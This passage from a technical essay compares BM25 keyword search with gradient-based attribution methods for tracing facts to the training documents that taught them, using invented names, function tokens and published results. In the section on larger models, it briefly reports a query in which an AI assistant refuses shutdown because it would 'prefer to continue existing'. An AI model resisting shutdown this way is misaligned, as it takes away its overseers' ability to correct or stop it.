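The rest of the formula multiplies the weight by a factor for repetition and length. In a document of average length, a word that occurs once has a factor of 1. Two occurrences raise it to 1.43 and three to 1.67, but it never exceeds 2.5. This levelling off, called saturation, reflects the fact that a second mention is some evidence that the document is about the subject, while a twentieth adds little. The length correction lowers the factor for long documents, which have more chances to contain any given word. A single occurrence has a factor of 0.69 in a document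 twice the average length and 1.29 in one half as long as average.

Akyürek and colleagues used a variant called BM25+ for FTRACE. It adds 1 to this factor so that containing a word still clearly raises a very long document's score. Its rarity weight, ln((N + 1) / n), is almost the same as BM25's for rare words. For example, a name that appears in 5 of a million documents gets a weight of 12.2 instead of 12.1.

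### Three documents scored by hand

Suppose someone plants the fact that an invented person, Tavrik, was born in Lisbon. The query, including its answer, is "Tavrik was born in Lisbon". In a collection of a million documents, 5 contain "Tavrik", 5,000 contain "Lisbon" and 300,000 contain "born". We leave out "was" and "in", as search programs often do with very common words. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each document below has average length and repeats no query word, so every factor is 1.

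| Document | "Tavrik" | "born" | "Lisbon" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavrik was born in Lisbon | 12.11 | 0.85 | 5.29 | 18.25 |
| Tavrik moved to Oslo yesterday | 12.11 | 0 | 0 | 12.11 |
| Mozart was born in Salzburg | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

The document that states the fact ranks first, far ahead of the one that shares only the phrasing. The name contributes two thirds of the winning score. Because the name adds so much, the document about Oslo, which is useless as a source for Tavrik's birthplace, would also outrank "Pessoa was born in Lisbon", which scores 6.14 by matching everything in the query except the name.

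But the name doesn't help BM25 rank the two documents about Tavrik, because it adds 12.11 to both scores. The difference comes from the words "born" and "Lisbon", which repeated mentions of the name can outweigh. If the document about Oslo had mentioned Tavrik three times at the same length, it would have scored 20.2 and ranked first.

*FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives a natural example with much the same three kinds of document. The query is the claim that the network of a company called Alloy Digital reaches more than 100 million unique visitors a month. BM25's top-ranked passage gave the figure as over 221 million, which supports the claim. The second put the reach of Alloy's media platforms at over 95 million, which the researchers count as contradicting the claim. The third shared some of the query's phrasing but had nothing to do with Alloy; it was about a franchise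 that had sold more than 26 million units.

### Rarity and exclusivity

Invented names are usually both rare, meaning that few documents contain the name, and exclusive, meaning that every document with the name states the queried fact. These two properties are easy to confuse. Many real people and places also have rare names, but their names are seldom exclusive.

In the Tavrik example, the advantage of word matching depends heavily on whether the name appears only in planted documents. Suppose first that all five documents with the name are planted and state, each in its own words, that Tavrik was born in Lisbon. A document that calls Tavrik a native of the Portuguese capital shares only the name with the query, but it still scores about 12, twice as much as the document about Pessoa. The five planted documents therefore take the first five places, and the MRR and Recall@5 are both 1. A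 planted document could fall behind only if it were several times longer than average and mentioned the name just once.

Suppose the name is just as rare, but only one of the five documents gives the birthplace, again in words that don't match the query. The other four describe Tavrik's travels. The rarity weight is still 12.1, and the same five documents fill the first five places. But the name doesn't distinguish the right document from the other four, so its position depends on how often each document repeats the name and how long each one is. If its place among the five were random, its reciprocal rank would average 0.46.

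A secondary advantage is that the name's rarity makes it outweigh the other words in the query. If 5,000 planted documents stated the fact, the name would still appear only in those documents, but its weight would be only 5.3. "Pessoa was born in Lisbon" would then rank above any planted document that shared only the name with the query. Most planted documents that also contained "Lisbon" or "born" would still rank above it.

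A combination of names can also be exclusive to a fact. In FTRACE-Synth, each invented entity appears in about ten facts, so only about a tenth of the documents that name an entity state any particular fact about it. But the query and its answer together contain two entities. Because the links between entities are random, two entities will seldom appear together in a document that doesn't link them, whereas real names such as Curie and Warsaw often do.

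### A unique word does not always win

Programmers invent names for functions and may use a name in only one file, so code contains something close to natural exclusive names. Radha and Goktas tested BM25 on 182,440 short documents of Go code. They measured the ranking with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the right document gets closer to the top of the first ten results.

One query included the name "handleWebSocketUpgrade", which appeared only in the correct document and had a rarity weight of 11.7, but BM25 ranked that document 23rd. The query's other words, "middleware", "auth" and "handle", had weights of 4.6, 3.9 and 2.5, which add up to 11.0. These words could outweigh the unique name in a document that was shorter or repeated them a little.

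Radha and Goktas replaced the logarithm in BM25 with a function that gives the rarest words far more weight, and the average score rose from 0.258 to 0.487. They then deleted from the queries every word that occurred in only one document, and the score fell by 0.435, nearly its whole value. Most of the score therefore depended on the unique names, which ordinary BM25 had given too little weight.

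The same change to the formula did not help on Python code, where programmers reuse ordinary words such as "value" and "data", or on three collections of ordinary text. An invented name in a tracing test is more like the names in the Go collection. It can identify the source almost by itself, but BM25 scores will fully reflect this only if the query contains few other informative words. In a long query with several moderately rare words, other documents can close the gap in score by matching those words.

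### Real names point to more than one thing

A search for a real name can return two kinds of irrelevant documents. Some are about something else with the same name. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes a question about Pierre, the city in South Dakota, for which a search system retrieved text about a basketball player called Pierre. Others are about the right subject but don't state the fact.

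Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured the first problem on a large scale. They labelled the people, places and things mentioned in English Wikipedia, so that they could tell whether "Buffalo" meant the city or the Buffalo Bills, a football team. They compared searches for strings of text with searches that used the labels. As the searches returned more results, the share of relevant passages fell to as low as 27 percent for string search but stayed above 97 percent with the labels. A passage counted as relevant if it mentioned the right entity, so the share that stated any particular fact about the entity would have been smaller still.

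The second problem can be severe even when the name is unambiguous. Chen and colleagues tested BM25 on VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions that pairs passages supporting a claim with versions that contradict it. The two versions usually share the name and most of the wording. With 10,000 passages to search, BM25 reached an F1 score of 0.55 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Adding 90,000 irrelevant passages lowered the score only to 0.53. Most of the difficulty must therefore have come from the original 10,000, as we'd expect if passages similar to the right one do more harm than a large number of irrelevant ones.

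Many tracing tests contain neither kind of irrelevant document. In the function task by Yu and colleagues, for example, the distractors name other functions, so only the relevant documents contain the queried name and BM25's recall hardly drops. The anti-documents that Li and colleagues wrote do repeat the name, which makes an invented subject more like a real one in this respect.

### One entity with several spellings

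If a name appears only in the supporting documents, matching on it returns no wrong documents. BM25 can find all the supporting documents only if they also spell the name as the query does. Akyürek and colleagues removed this second condition by giving each entity four surface forms.

The consequences for a query about "entity-4" depend on tokenization, the step that splits text into words:

| Document's spelling | Match with "entity-4", splitting at spaces | Match with "entity-4", splitting at spaces and hyphens |
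|---|---|---|
| entity-4 | The whole name | "entity" and "4" |
| 4-entity | None | "entity" and "4" |
| entity-IV | None | "entity" |
| IV-entity | None | "entity" |

Akyürek and colleagues split text only at spaces, so names match only if they are spelled identically. If they had also split at hyphens, the two spellings with Arabic numerals would have matched through "4". All four would have shared "entity", but that word occurs in every document and so has practically no weight. Neither rule would match "4" with "IV". A language model can learn that these are the same number, or at least that the four names are interchangeable, so methods that use the model could link spellings that BM25 can't.

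We can estimate how much spelling variation hurts BM25. If each document's spellings are random, a quarter of the supporting documents spell any one name as the query does, and a sixteenth spell both names that way. With about 125 supporting documents per query, that makes about eight full matches, too few to fill the first ten places. BM25 got about five of its first ten results right. It may have missed some matches because one wording of a relation is "4-entity's birth place is", and splitting at spaces makes "4-entity's" a different word from "4-entity".

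BM25 still usually ranked a supporting document first or near the top. Among so many documents, a few are likely to have the same spellings as the query by chance, which is enough for a high MRR. One query stated that an award was "given to entity-2686". The document that BM25 ranked first expressed this fact in the other wording, "was awarded the", but it spelled both names exactly as in the query, and the unrelated fact beside it contained the words "given to".

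Real names also vary. Gottesman and colleagues point out that an article may call the Buffalo Bills "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". Giving invented names several spellings therefore makes the facts more natural in one way. But FTRACE-Synth probably goes too far, because the variants of a real name tend to share a word. A search for "Buffalo Bills" finds "the Bills", but when text is split at spaces, a search for "entity-4" finds none of that name's other three forms.

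Tokenization can affect BM25 as much as the formula does. On 50,000 of the Go documents, Radha and Goktas measured an NDCG@10 of 0.149 when they split only at spaces and 0.309 with the search program's default rules. Breaking names such as "handleWebSocketUpgrade" into their parts raised the score to 0.469, and indexing both the parts and the whole name raised it to 0.563. In Python, splitting at spaces worked best. *BM25S* (2024), which compares several versions of BM25 on ordinary text, suggests that one version probably scored differently because it split words into smaller pieces. Splitting an invented name this way could make it less distinctive, since pieces like "Tav" and "rik" may occur in other words. A BM25 score on invented names is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tokenization rules.

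### Rare real names also favour BM25 over its rivals

If rare names are enough to favour BM25, it should also have an advantage on questions about obscure real people. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, using a dataset called EntityQuestions. They took real facts from TREx, also the source of the real half of FTRACE, and turned them into template questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They compared BM25 with DPR, a dense retriever (a model trained to give questions and the passages that answer them similar representations).

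On Natural Questions, a standard question set, DPR's top 20 passages contained the answer 80 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for BM25. On EntityQuestions, BM25 did better, with 72 percent to DPR's 50 percent. On questions about whom someone had married, BM25 succeeded 90 percent of the time and DPR 36 percent.

DPR often confused similar names. Its first passage for Arve Furset, a Norwegian composer, was about Gard Agdi, a figure from Norse legend. When asked who created the television series *Veep*, it returned passages about Beep the Meep, a character from a *Doctor Who* comic. BM25 treats "Veep" and "Beep" as different words, so it is much less likely to make this kind of mistake.

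The researchers then grouped subjects by how many links point to their Wikipedia pages. DPR did well on the best-known subjects but got worse quickly as subjects became rarer, while BM25 was less affected by rarity. BM25's advantage on rare names therefore came largely from DPR's decline.

A newer comparison in *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives similar results on EntityQuestions and PopQA, another set of questions about real entities. The scores are the percentages of questions for which the answer appeared in the top ten passages. "Rare" entities have a frequency between 10 and 100, and "common" entities have a frequency above 10,000.

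| Method | PopQA, rare | PopQA, common | EntityQuestions, rare | EntityQuestions, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 53.8 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| Contriever | 52.3 | 80.0 | 42.9 | 57.3 |
| NV-Embed | 55.0 | 89.9 | 48.4 | 71.5 |
| RPDR | 74.5 | 81.3 | 54.6 | 62.7 |

BM25 beats two existing dense retrievers, Contriever and NV-Embed, on rare names in PopQA, but is only level with NV-Embed on those in EntityQuestions. BM25's own scores do not rise steadily as names get rarer. It scores higher on rare names than on common ones in PopQA, but lower in EntityQuestions. Its lowest scores in both datasets are for names of intermediate rarity, at 46.2 in PopQA and 41.9 in EntityQuestions.

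This may be because the formula gives a rarer name the same extra weight in every document that contains it, so the order among those documents may not change. A rarer name does appear in fewer competing documents, but there also tend to be fewer passages that contain the answer, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

Dense retrievers can also learn to handle rare names. RPDR, in the last row of the table, is Contriever trained further on synthetic questions about obscure real entities, and it beats BM25 on the rare names in both sets. Sciavolino and colleagues had already seen a similar gain when they trained DPR on birthplace questions about people whose names did not appear in the test. Its score on such questions rose from 25 to 74 percent, just short of BM25's 75, so the unfamiliar form of the question had been a large part of the problem.

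Zhang and colleagues report that RPDR improved most on rare names with simple spellings, such as John XIX, and still did poorly on names with unusual spellings. They got better results by sending some questions to BM25 instead. Many invented names would probably be hard for RPDR too, although nobody seems to have tested this.

These studies have two limitations as evidence about fact tracing. They count a passage as correct if it contains the answer, even if it doesn't state the fact, which makes success easier for every method. They also provide no evidence about gradient methods. Dense retrievers resemble the tracing methods that compare internal representations, but they are separate models trained for search.

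### When an invented name inflates BM25's score

Part of BM25's advantage on invented facts also appears on real facts. Word matching is better than many dense retrievers at telling unfamiliar names apart, whether the names belong to fictional governments or real Norwegian composers. A test is therefore not misleading merely because it shows BM25 ahead on rare invented names.

BM25 found the answers to only about half to two thirds of the questions about rare entities in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, even under a generous measure and with ten attempts. Its perfect recall on Yu and colleagues' invented functions came partly from the small collection and partly from the unique, consistently spelled names. That score is little evidence of how well BM25 would find a fact among other facts about the same subject.

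A rare real name can come close to this. If the only document about an obscure composer is a short encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace, his name is enough to find the source. An invented person with a single short biography is a fair imitation of that case. The imitation is less fair when dozens of documents about the invented person all repeat the same fact, because documents about a real person would also cover the rest of that person's life. If the collection included many documents about the rest of the invented person's life, the name would narrow the search to the right person, as a rare real name does, and BM25 would have to find the fact from the remaining words.

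## Does a rare token give gradient methods an advantage?

A basic gradient method has no rarity weight like BM25's, but a name or answer that appears in only a few documents can still raise those documents' scores. How much a rare token helps depends on how confidently the model already predicts it, which of the model's parameters the method examines, and how the method combines the scores of a document's tokens. In the most detailed test with invented tokens, most gradient methods gained so little from these tokens that they missed the great majority of the right documents.

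### The dot product and the cosine

A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. The usual loss for one token, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases, and a training step moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Let g(d) be the gradient for a training document and g(q) the gradient for the query's answer. One training step of size η on the document changes the query's loss by approximately

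−η × g(q) · g(d)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If the dot product is large and positive, training on the document should make the answer more probable. The simplest gradient methods use it as the score, and TracIn sums it over several saved versions of the model.

A document with a large gradient can get a high score even if it has little to do with the query. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 0). A document with gradient (2, 0) pushes the model in exactly the right direction and scores 2. Another with gradient (5, 12) scores 5, although most of its push goes elsewhere. The cosine form divides by the lengths of both gradients:

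g(q) · g(d) / (|g(q)| × |g(d)|)

The two documents now score 1 and 0.38. On real facts, Akyürek and colleagues found that replacing the cosine with the raw product lowered TracIn's MRR by 0.33 with model versions from the original training, but by only about 0.03 with versions from fine-tuning.

To see where a shared token enters the score, we can break it down into pairs of tokens, one from the document and one from the query. Most of a language model's parameters belong to layers that multiply an incoming list of numbers by a table of weights. In such a layer, each pair contributes

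(a · a′) × (e · e′)

Here a and a′ are the lists that enter the layer at the two tokens. The error signals e and e′ describe how the loss at each token depends on the layer's output. The whole score is the sum over all pairs and layers. A shared token can make the incoming lists, the error signals, or both more alike.

### A shared name at the input

A language model starts by looking up each token in its embedding table, which has one row of numbers per token. For this table, a · a′ is simply 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. A text's gradient is therefore zero in every row whose token the text doesn't contain, and only shared tokens add to the dot product:

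score = sum over shared tokens w of g_w(q) · g_w(d)

where g_w is the part of the gradient that belongs to the row for w. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, derived this formula and built a method on it, TracIn-WE, which examines only the embedding table. They tested it on classifiers, models that sort texts into categories.

Like BM25, TracIn-WE adds up contributions from shared words, but it has no fixed weight for each word. A word's contribution depends on how the model processed it in both texts, and it can be negative. Yeh and colleagues compared sentence pairs containing the word "not". Its contribution was 0.34 when it negated a similar statement in both sentences, but −0.05 when it was part of the phrase "not only" in one of them.

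To check that TracIn-WE did more than match words, researchers compared it with a version that replaced the gradient similarity with TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that also favours rare words. They removed the training examples each method ranked highest and retrained the model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing TracIn-WE's selections lowered the model's score for the right category by 0.198 on average, and removing the TF-IDF version's lowered it by 0.004. For toxic comments, where particular words matter more, the drops were closer, at 0.100 and 0.067.

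A rare name can help TracIn-WE because few documents contain it. A word like "the" raises or lowers the score of nearly every document, while the embedding row for an invented name can affect only the scores of documents that contain the name. As with BM25, the name identifies the right documents only if no others contain it.

Two details weaken the effect in practice. Models usually split an unfamiliar name into pieces, so a name like "Zorgon" might share rows with ordinary words. Many models also use the same table to produce their output, so every prediction sends a small gradient to every row, including those of absent tokens.

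Akyürek and colleagues tried TracIn on different layers and got their best results on real facts from the embedding table alone. This surprised them because most earlier work had used the last layer. The result fits the view that matching words helps gradient methods find documents that state a fact. The method may still have used more than matching words, since the error signals reach the embedding table through all the later layers and carry information about context.

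### A shared answer at the output

At the other end of the model, the error signal has one number for each token in the vocabulary. It is p − 1 for the correct token and simply the predicted probability for every other token. If a document and a query have the same correct token, with probabilities p and p′, the dot product of their error signals includes the term

(1 − p) × (1 − p′)

| Probability of the answer in both texts | Shared term |
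|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 |

The incorrect tokens add a second term, which is small if the model spreads the remaining probability over many tokens. If the two texts have different answers and the model gives each answer a low probability in the other text, the whole product is close to zero. A shared answer therefore produces a strong match while the model still gives it a low probability, but the match is almost 400 times weaker once that probability reaches 0.95.

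An invented answer starts with a very low probability, so it gives a gradient method a strong signal early in fine-tuning. Successful fine-tuning then removes most of that signal. A method that uses only the finished model therefore computes the cross-entropy gradient when the fact's effect on it is weakest. The factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token, affects every layer because all the error signals start at the output. For a query with a one-token answer, the query's factor multiplies every document's score equally and can't change the ranking. The factors for a document's tokens can change it, because they give less weight to tokens the model has learned than to tokens it still predicts badly.

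Akyürek and colleagues noticed that the methods that use the model tended to retrieve examples with the same answer as the query, so the team included documents with that answer among each query's candidates. Their crude rule of ranking by the answer alone did much better on invented facts than on real ones, so a shared answer is a better clue in the invented data. TracIn scored far above this rule on both kinds of fact, so it used more than the answer.

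One of their side experiments seems to show the effect of the factor 1 − p. Every answer in their data ends with the same marker. Including the marker in the gradient lowered TracIn's MRR on real facts by 0.25 with model versions from the original training, which had taught the model to produce several answers in a row. Those versions would have given the marker a low probability after the first answer, so it would have added a large shared term to every document's score. With versions from fine-tuning, which should have made the marker probable, including it did not lower MRR.

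### Token overlap in larger models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) examines what gradient methods retrieve for models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. It uses EK-FAC and covers only the parameters of the multilayer perceptrons, which are processing blocks found throughout the network. This excludes the embedding table, so any effect of a shared token had to come through the later layers.

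For the smallest model, the matches were often superficial. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down because it would "prefer to continue existing". The 20 highest-ranked passages all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little to do with its subject; one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passages shared few tokens with the query, and the highest-ranked one came from a science-fiction novel in which a computer called Hal asks a departing crew to stay.

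Another query comes closer to a test of rare names. It contained a comic account of Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, with references to the band Nickelback and a game called "ball-in-a-cup". All of the smallest model's top 50 passages contained distinctive words like these, and none had a deeper connection to the query. The largest model's top 50 included political satire and parodies.

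Simple factual queries did not follow this pattern. For the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, the top passages for both models contained the key terms. The 100 most influential passages for such queries often contained the information needed for the answer, whatever the model's size. Using a larger model therefore does not necessarily make overlap matter less in fact tracing. When Grosse and colleagues restricted the calculation to the lowest or highest layers of the largest model, the top passages clearly shared tokens with the query's answer, while the middle layers gave more thematic matches. For simple factual queries, most of the influence was in the upper layers.

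The best evidence that gradient methods do more than match words is their sensitivity to word order. Grosse and colleagues found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order, whereas BM25 would give both orders the same score. The researchers read the passages for a limited number of queries, so these results are better evidence that the effect can occur than of how often it does.

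### Similar answers without shared words

More recent work suggests that gradients respond strongly to the form of an answer. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice from A to D, a choice from 1 to 4, and JSON. They left the embedding and output tables out of the gradients so that answers with the same words couldn't match there directly.

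After a correction for noise, gradients for questions from different benchmarks had an average cosine of about 0.4 if the questions used the same format. The cosine was about zero for questions from the same benchmark that required different kinds of answers. Gradients for questions with choices from A to D also matched those for questions with choices from 1 to 4, so the answers didn't have to share a token. The experiment used short question-and-answer examples and counted only the loss on the answer. In a fact-tracing test, this sensitivity to format could favour documents that answer a similar kind of question over documents that state the fact.

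Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. In one test, they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Between gradient methods and word-matching methods such as BM25, these predictions were right at most about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the results they read, gradient methods often grouped examples with a similar structure but few shared keywords, while BM25 often matched repeated instructions.

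This is good evidence that gradient methods do not just perform word search. It is weaker evidence about rare names, because Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement over 1,000 random documents from each dataset. Two methods could disagree about nearly all of these documents and still both respond to an invented name that appears in five of them.

### Could curvature corrections favour rare tokens?

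EK-FAC and similar methods insert a correction between the two gradients:

score = g(q) · H⁻¹ g(d)

H describes the curvature of the training loss in different directions. Methods often estimate it from the average squared gradients of the training documents. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, then shrinks the directions in which many documents have large gradients and enlarges the others.

In principle, dividing by the average squared gradient could act as a rarity weight. If a parameter matters only when one particular token occurs, and that token is in n of N documents, the parameter's average squared gradient is proportional to n/N. Dividing by that average therefore multiplies the token's contribution by N/n. In a collection of a million documents, the multiplier would be 200,000 for a name in 5 documents and 200 for a name in 5,000. BM25's logarithm keeps the gap between them far smaller.

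This argument follows from the formula, but real methods depart from it. They usually add a constant, called damping, to the curvature to stop the multiplier from becoming enormous. Outside the embedding table, few parameters are likely to be used for just one token, so the correction can't isolate a rare name as cleanly there.

Grosse and colleagues searched 100,000 passages for the inflation query with the 810-million-parameter model. Of the 50 passages that EK-FAC ranked highest, 36 contained "inflation", "measure" or "consumer price index". Only 10 of the top 50 did with the plain dot product, and the top passage was about damaged cars. EK-FAC's correction therefore helped the method find passages that shared the query's words. But these words are common, so the result doesn't show that the correction would help more with rarer ones.

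### Invented function names as a test

The function task by Yu and colleagues is the most detailed test of invented tokens. Each of the 300 function names and 101 values is a single new token. The released files use names such as B07 for a function and V07 for the value it returns. No two functions return the same value.

The researchers kept the wording of the queries out of the supporting documents. A query such as "The output of B07(67) is" always uses an input from 1 to 100. The supporting documents use only inputs outside that range and never contain the phrase "the output of". Each distractor is a single line that copies the query's format, uses an input from 1 to 100 and gives the right value, but for another function, as in "The output of A07(31) is V07". There is one distractor for every supporting document.

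The table shows the share of supporting documents that each method recovered for 50 functions. Since every function has the same number of documents, a random ranking would score 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 documents | 50 documents | 1 document, with distractors | 5 documents, with distractors | 50 documents, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
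| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Internal representations | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A failure to learn the facts can't explain the low scores. Without distractors, the models answered 89 percent of test questions correctly after training on one document per fact, and 100 percent after training on five or more. With distractors, average accuracy was between 78 and 99 percent.

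The decline of TRAK and EK-FAC is harder to interpret. The collection grows with the number of documents per fact, so each name always appears in 2 percent of the supporting documents. But Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000 in the tests without distractors, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only 4 times when there were 50.

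TRAK also compresses each gradient, here to 4,000 numbers. When it kept 126,976 numbers instead, its recall fell from 0.97 to 0.51, rather than from 0.88 to 0.07. Much of the drop therefore came from the compression, and the rest could come from the growing number of documents, less training on each, or both.

The results don't settle whether curvature corrections favour rare tokens. With one document per fact, EK-FAC recovered 70 percent of the documents, while Grad-Dot, which uses the same gradients without the correction, recovered 1 percent. EK-FAC had almost no damping here, so damping would have done little to suppress an effect of rarity. But when the number of functions rose from 50 to 100, with ten documents each, every name became rarer relative to the collection, and EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The model also read each document half as many times in the larger test,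 so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity either.

### Why distractors barely affected BM25

The distractors copy almost everything in the query except the function's name, and BM25 can find the supporting documents with little more than that name. With ten supporting documents per fact and an equal number of distractors, the collection has 1,000 documents. The name B07 appears in 10 of them and has a rarity weight of 4.5. The value V07 appears in 20, half of them distractors, and has a weight of 3.9. Every distractor contains "output", so the word is in at least half of the collection and adds little to a document's score.

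Suppose a supporting document of typical length mentions the name and the value eight times each. With the settings Yu and colleagues used, BM25 gives it a score of about 16 for these two tokens. A distractor with the right value gets about 6.5, even with BM25's bonus for short documents. A distractor that happens to contain the query's input number gains almost 9 points, which may explain some of BM25's mistakes.

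This calculation assumes that BM25 treats B07 as one word. Yu and colleagues split the text with a regular expression, a rule for recognising patterns of characters, but don't say which one. If it separated letters from digits, B07, A07 and V07 would all contain the word "07", and the distractors would match it twice. BM25's nearly perfect recall suggests that the rule kept the names whole.

### Which parameters the gradient methods examined

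The gradient methods did not have the same direct access to the names. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added tables of weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also trained embedding rows for the new tokens, which the model needs to use those tokens. But they computed the tracing gradients only for the 130 million LoRA parameters, not for the new embedding rows.

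This excludes the parameters that make it easiest to match a name. Under the formula from Yeh and colleagues, looking up B07 produces a gradient only in that token's row, and no distractor contains the token. A method that included the row might have recovered many more supporting documents. Its score would be open to the same objection as BM25's, because the method would have found the documents by matching the name.

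The test therefore shows only that the names had too little effect on the rest of the network's gradients for the standard methods to find the documents, not that gradients are insensitive to new names in general. This result matters in practice because other researchers also leave out the embedding table, as Grosse and colleagues did.

### Changing the loss and counting fewer tokens

Yu and colleagues looked at the scores of individual tokens and found two reasons why the relevant ones had so little effect. One is the factor 1 − p. By the end of training, the model predicts the value of a function confidently, so the tokens that state the fact contribute almost nothing. The researchers removed the factor by replacing the cross-entropy loss with the negative log-odds,

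−ln (p / (1 − p))

The effect comes from the difference in slope between the two losses. With respect to p, the slope of cross-entropy is −1/p and the slope of the negative log-odds is −1/(p(1 − p)). The first is 1 − p times the second, and the same is true of the gradients for every parameter. Switching to log-odds makes a token's gradient 20 times larger at p = 0.95, but makes almost no difference at p = 0.01.

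The switch affects only the tracing, so the model never trained on the new loss. When the model first trained on the documents, p was small and the factor was close to 1. Removing the factor from the finished model's gradients may therefore bring them closer to the gradients from which it learned the fact.

The other problem is that the standard score averages over all of the roughly 250 tokens in a supporting document, and only a few of them state what the function returns. Yu and colleagues instead averaged only the ten tokens with the highest scores.

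The next table separates the effects of the two changes. It gives the recall of Grad-Dot and EK-FAC, averaged over tests with different numbers of documents per fact.

| Loss and tokens counted | Grad-Dot, functions | Grad-Dot, functions with distractors | Grad-Dot, routing rules | EK-FAC, functions | EK-FAC, functions with distractors | EK-FAC, routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, average of all | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
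| Cross-entropy, top ten | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Log-odds, average of all | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Log-odds, sum of all | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Log-odds, top ten | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Without distractors, changing the loss was enough for both methods. With distractors, it helped little when the score was an average over tokens, but Grad-Dot's recall rose from 0.05 to 0.85 when the researchers summed the token scores instead. Averaging favors distractors because one well-matched token raises the average of a distractor of about 12 tokens far more than that of a 250-token document.

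Another reason TRAK failed on the distractors is that it multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. This multiplier was less than 0.01 for the supporting documents, which the model had nearly memorized, and almost 0.2 for the distractors, which it predicted less well. This favored the distractors by roughly 20 to 1. Without the multiplier, TRAK's recall with distractors rose from 0.01 to 0.85 for one document per fact, but it was still zero for 50 documents per fact.

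The distractors were much shorter than the supporting documents and harder for the model to predict, and both properties raised their scores. The poor results of gradient methods with distractors therefore don't show that imitating the query's wording caused the errors. A fairer comparison would use distractors that are as long as the supporting documents and that the model had learned equally well.

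### The name or the answer?

For the six methods to which Yu and colleagues could apply both changes, recall rose by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points. The gradients evidently contained the information, but it may not have come from the function's name. After the change of loss, the function's value appeared among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens 5 to 11 times as often as its share of the text would predict. No other type of token, including the name, appeared there more than 1.4 times as often as its share would predict.

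Each value belongs to one function, so in the test without distractors a method could recover every supporting document just by matching the answer. This makes the new answer tokens as much of a shortcut as the new names. The answer doesn't identify a routing rule, because every rule sends objects to the same two queues. For the routing rules, the changes raised EK-FAC's recall only to 0.55 and Grad-Dot's to 0.31, as we'd expect if the methods had relied heavily on the answer. But these rules are harder to learn, which could also have lowered the scores.

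A method that matches on the answer alone could still rank the supporting documents above the distractors, as the improved methods did. Both kinds of document give the right value, but a supporting document states it at least several times and a distractor only once. An average of the ten highest-scoring tokens can therefore favour the supporting document even if the method ignores the name. To test whether gradients connect the name with the answer, researchers could have many functions return the same value and write documents about all of them in the same style and at the same length. The answer alone would then match documents about many functions, and only its combination with the name would identify the right ones.

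## Do templates and machine-written documents add to the overlap?

A query could give away its source by sharing unusual wording with it, even if every planted fact involved people with ordinary names. To guard against this, Yu and colleagues excluded the phrase "the output of" from their supporting documents. In other collections of invented facts, a language model writes the questions with the documents in its prompt, so it can easily reuse their wording. Shared wording helps a search only if it occurs in the right documents and in few others.

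### Phrasing that identifies a document and phrasing that doesn't

Suppose a test has 1,000 planted documents, ten for each of 100 facts, and one query is "Tavrik's natal city is Lisbon". Only the ten documents about Tavrik's birthplace contain the word "natal". Documents about other people's birthplaces use "was born in" or "comes from". BM25 then gives "natal" a rarity weight of 4.5, the same as "Tavrik". Renaming Tavrik "John" would make the name a weaker clue, but "natal" would still match only those ten documents.

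If all 1,000 documents follow the same template and mention somebody's natal city, the word "natal" has almost no weight, because it doesn't help distinguish one document from another. The table adds two more cases.

| Documents that contain "natal" | Rest of the collection | Rarity weight | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 that state the fact | 990 planted documents | 4.5 | The document states this fact |
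| All 250 about birthplaces | 750 planted documents | 1.1 | The document gives somebody's birthplace |
| All 1,000 planted documents | Nothing else | About 0 | Nothing |
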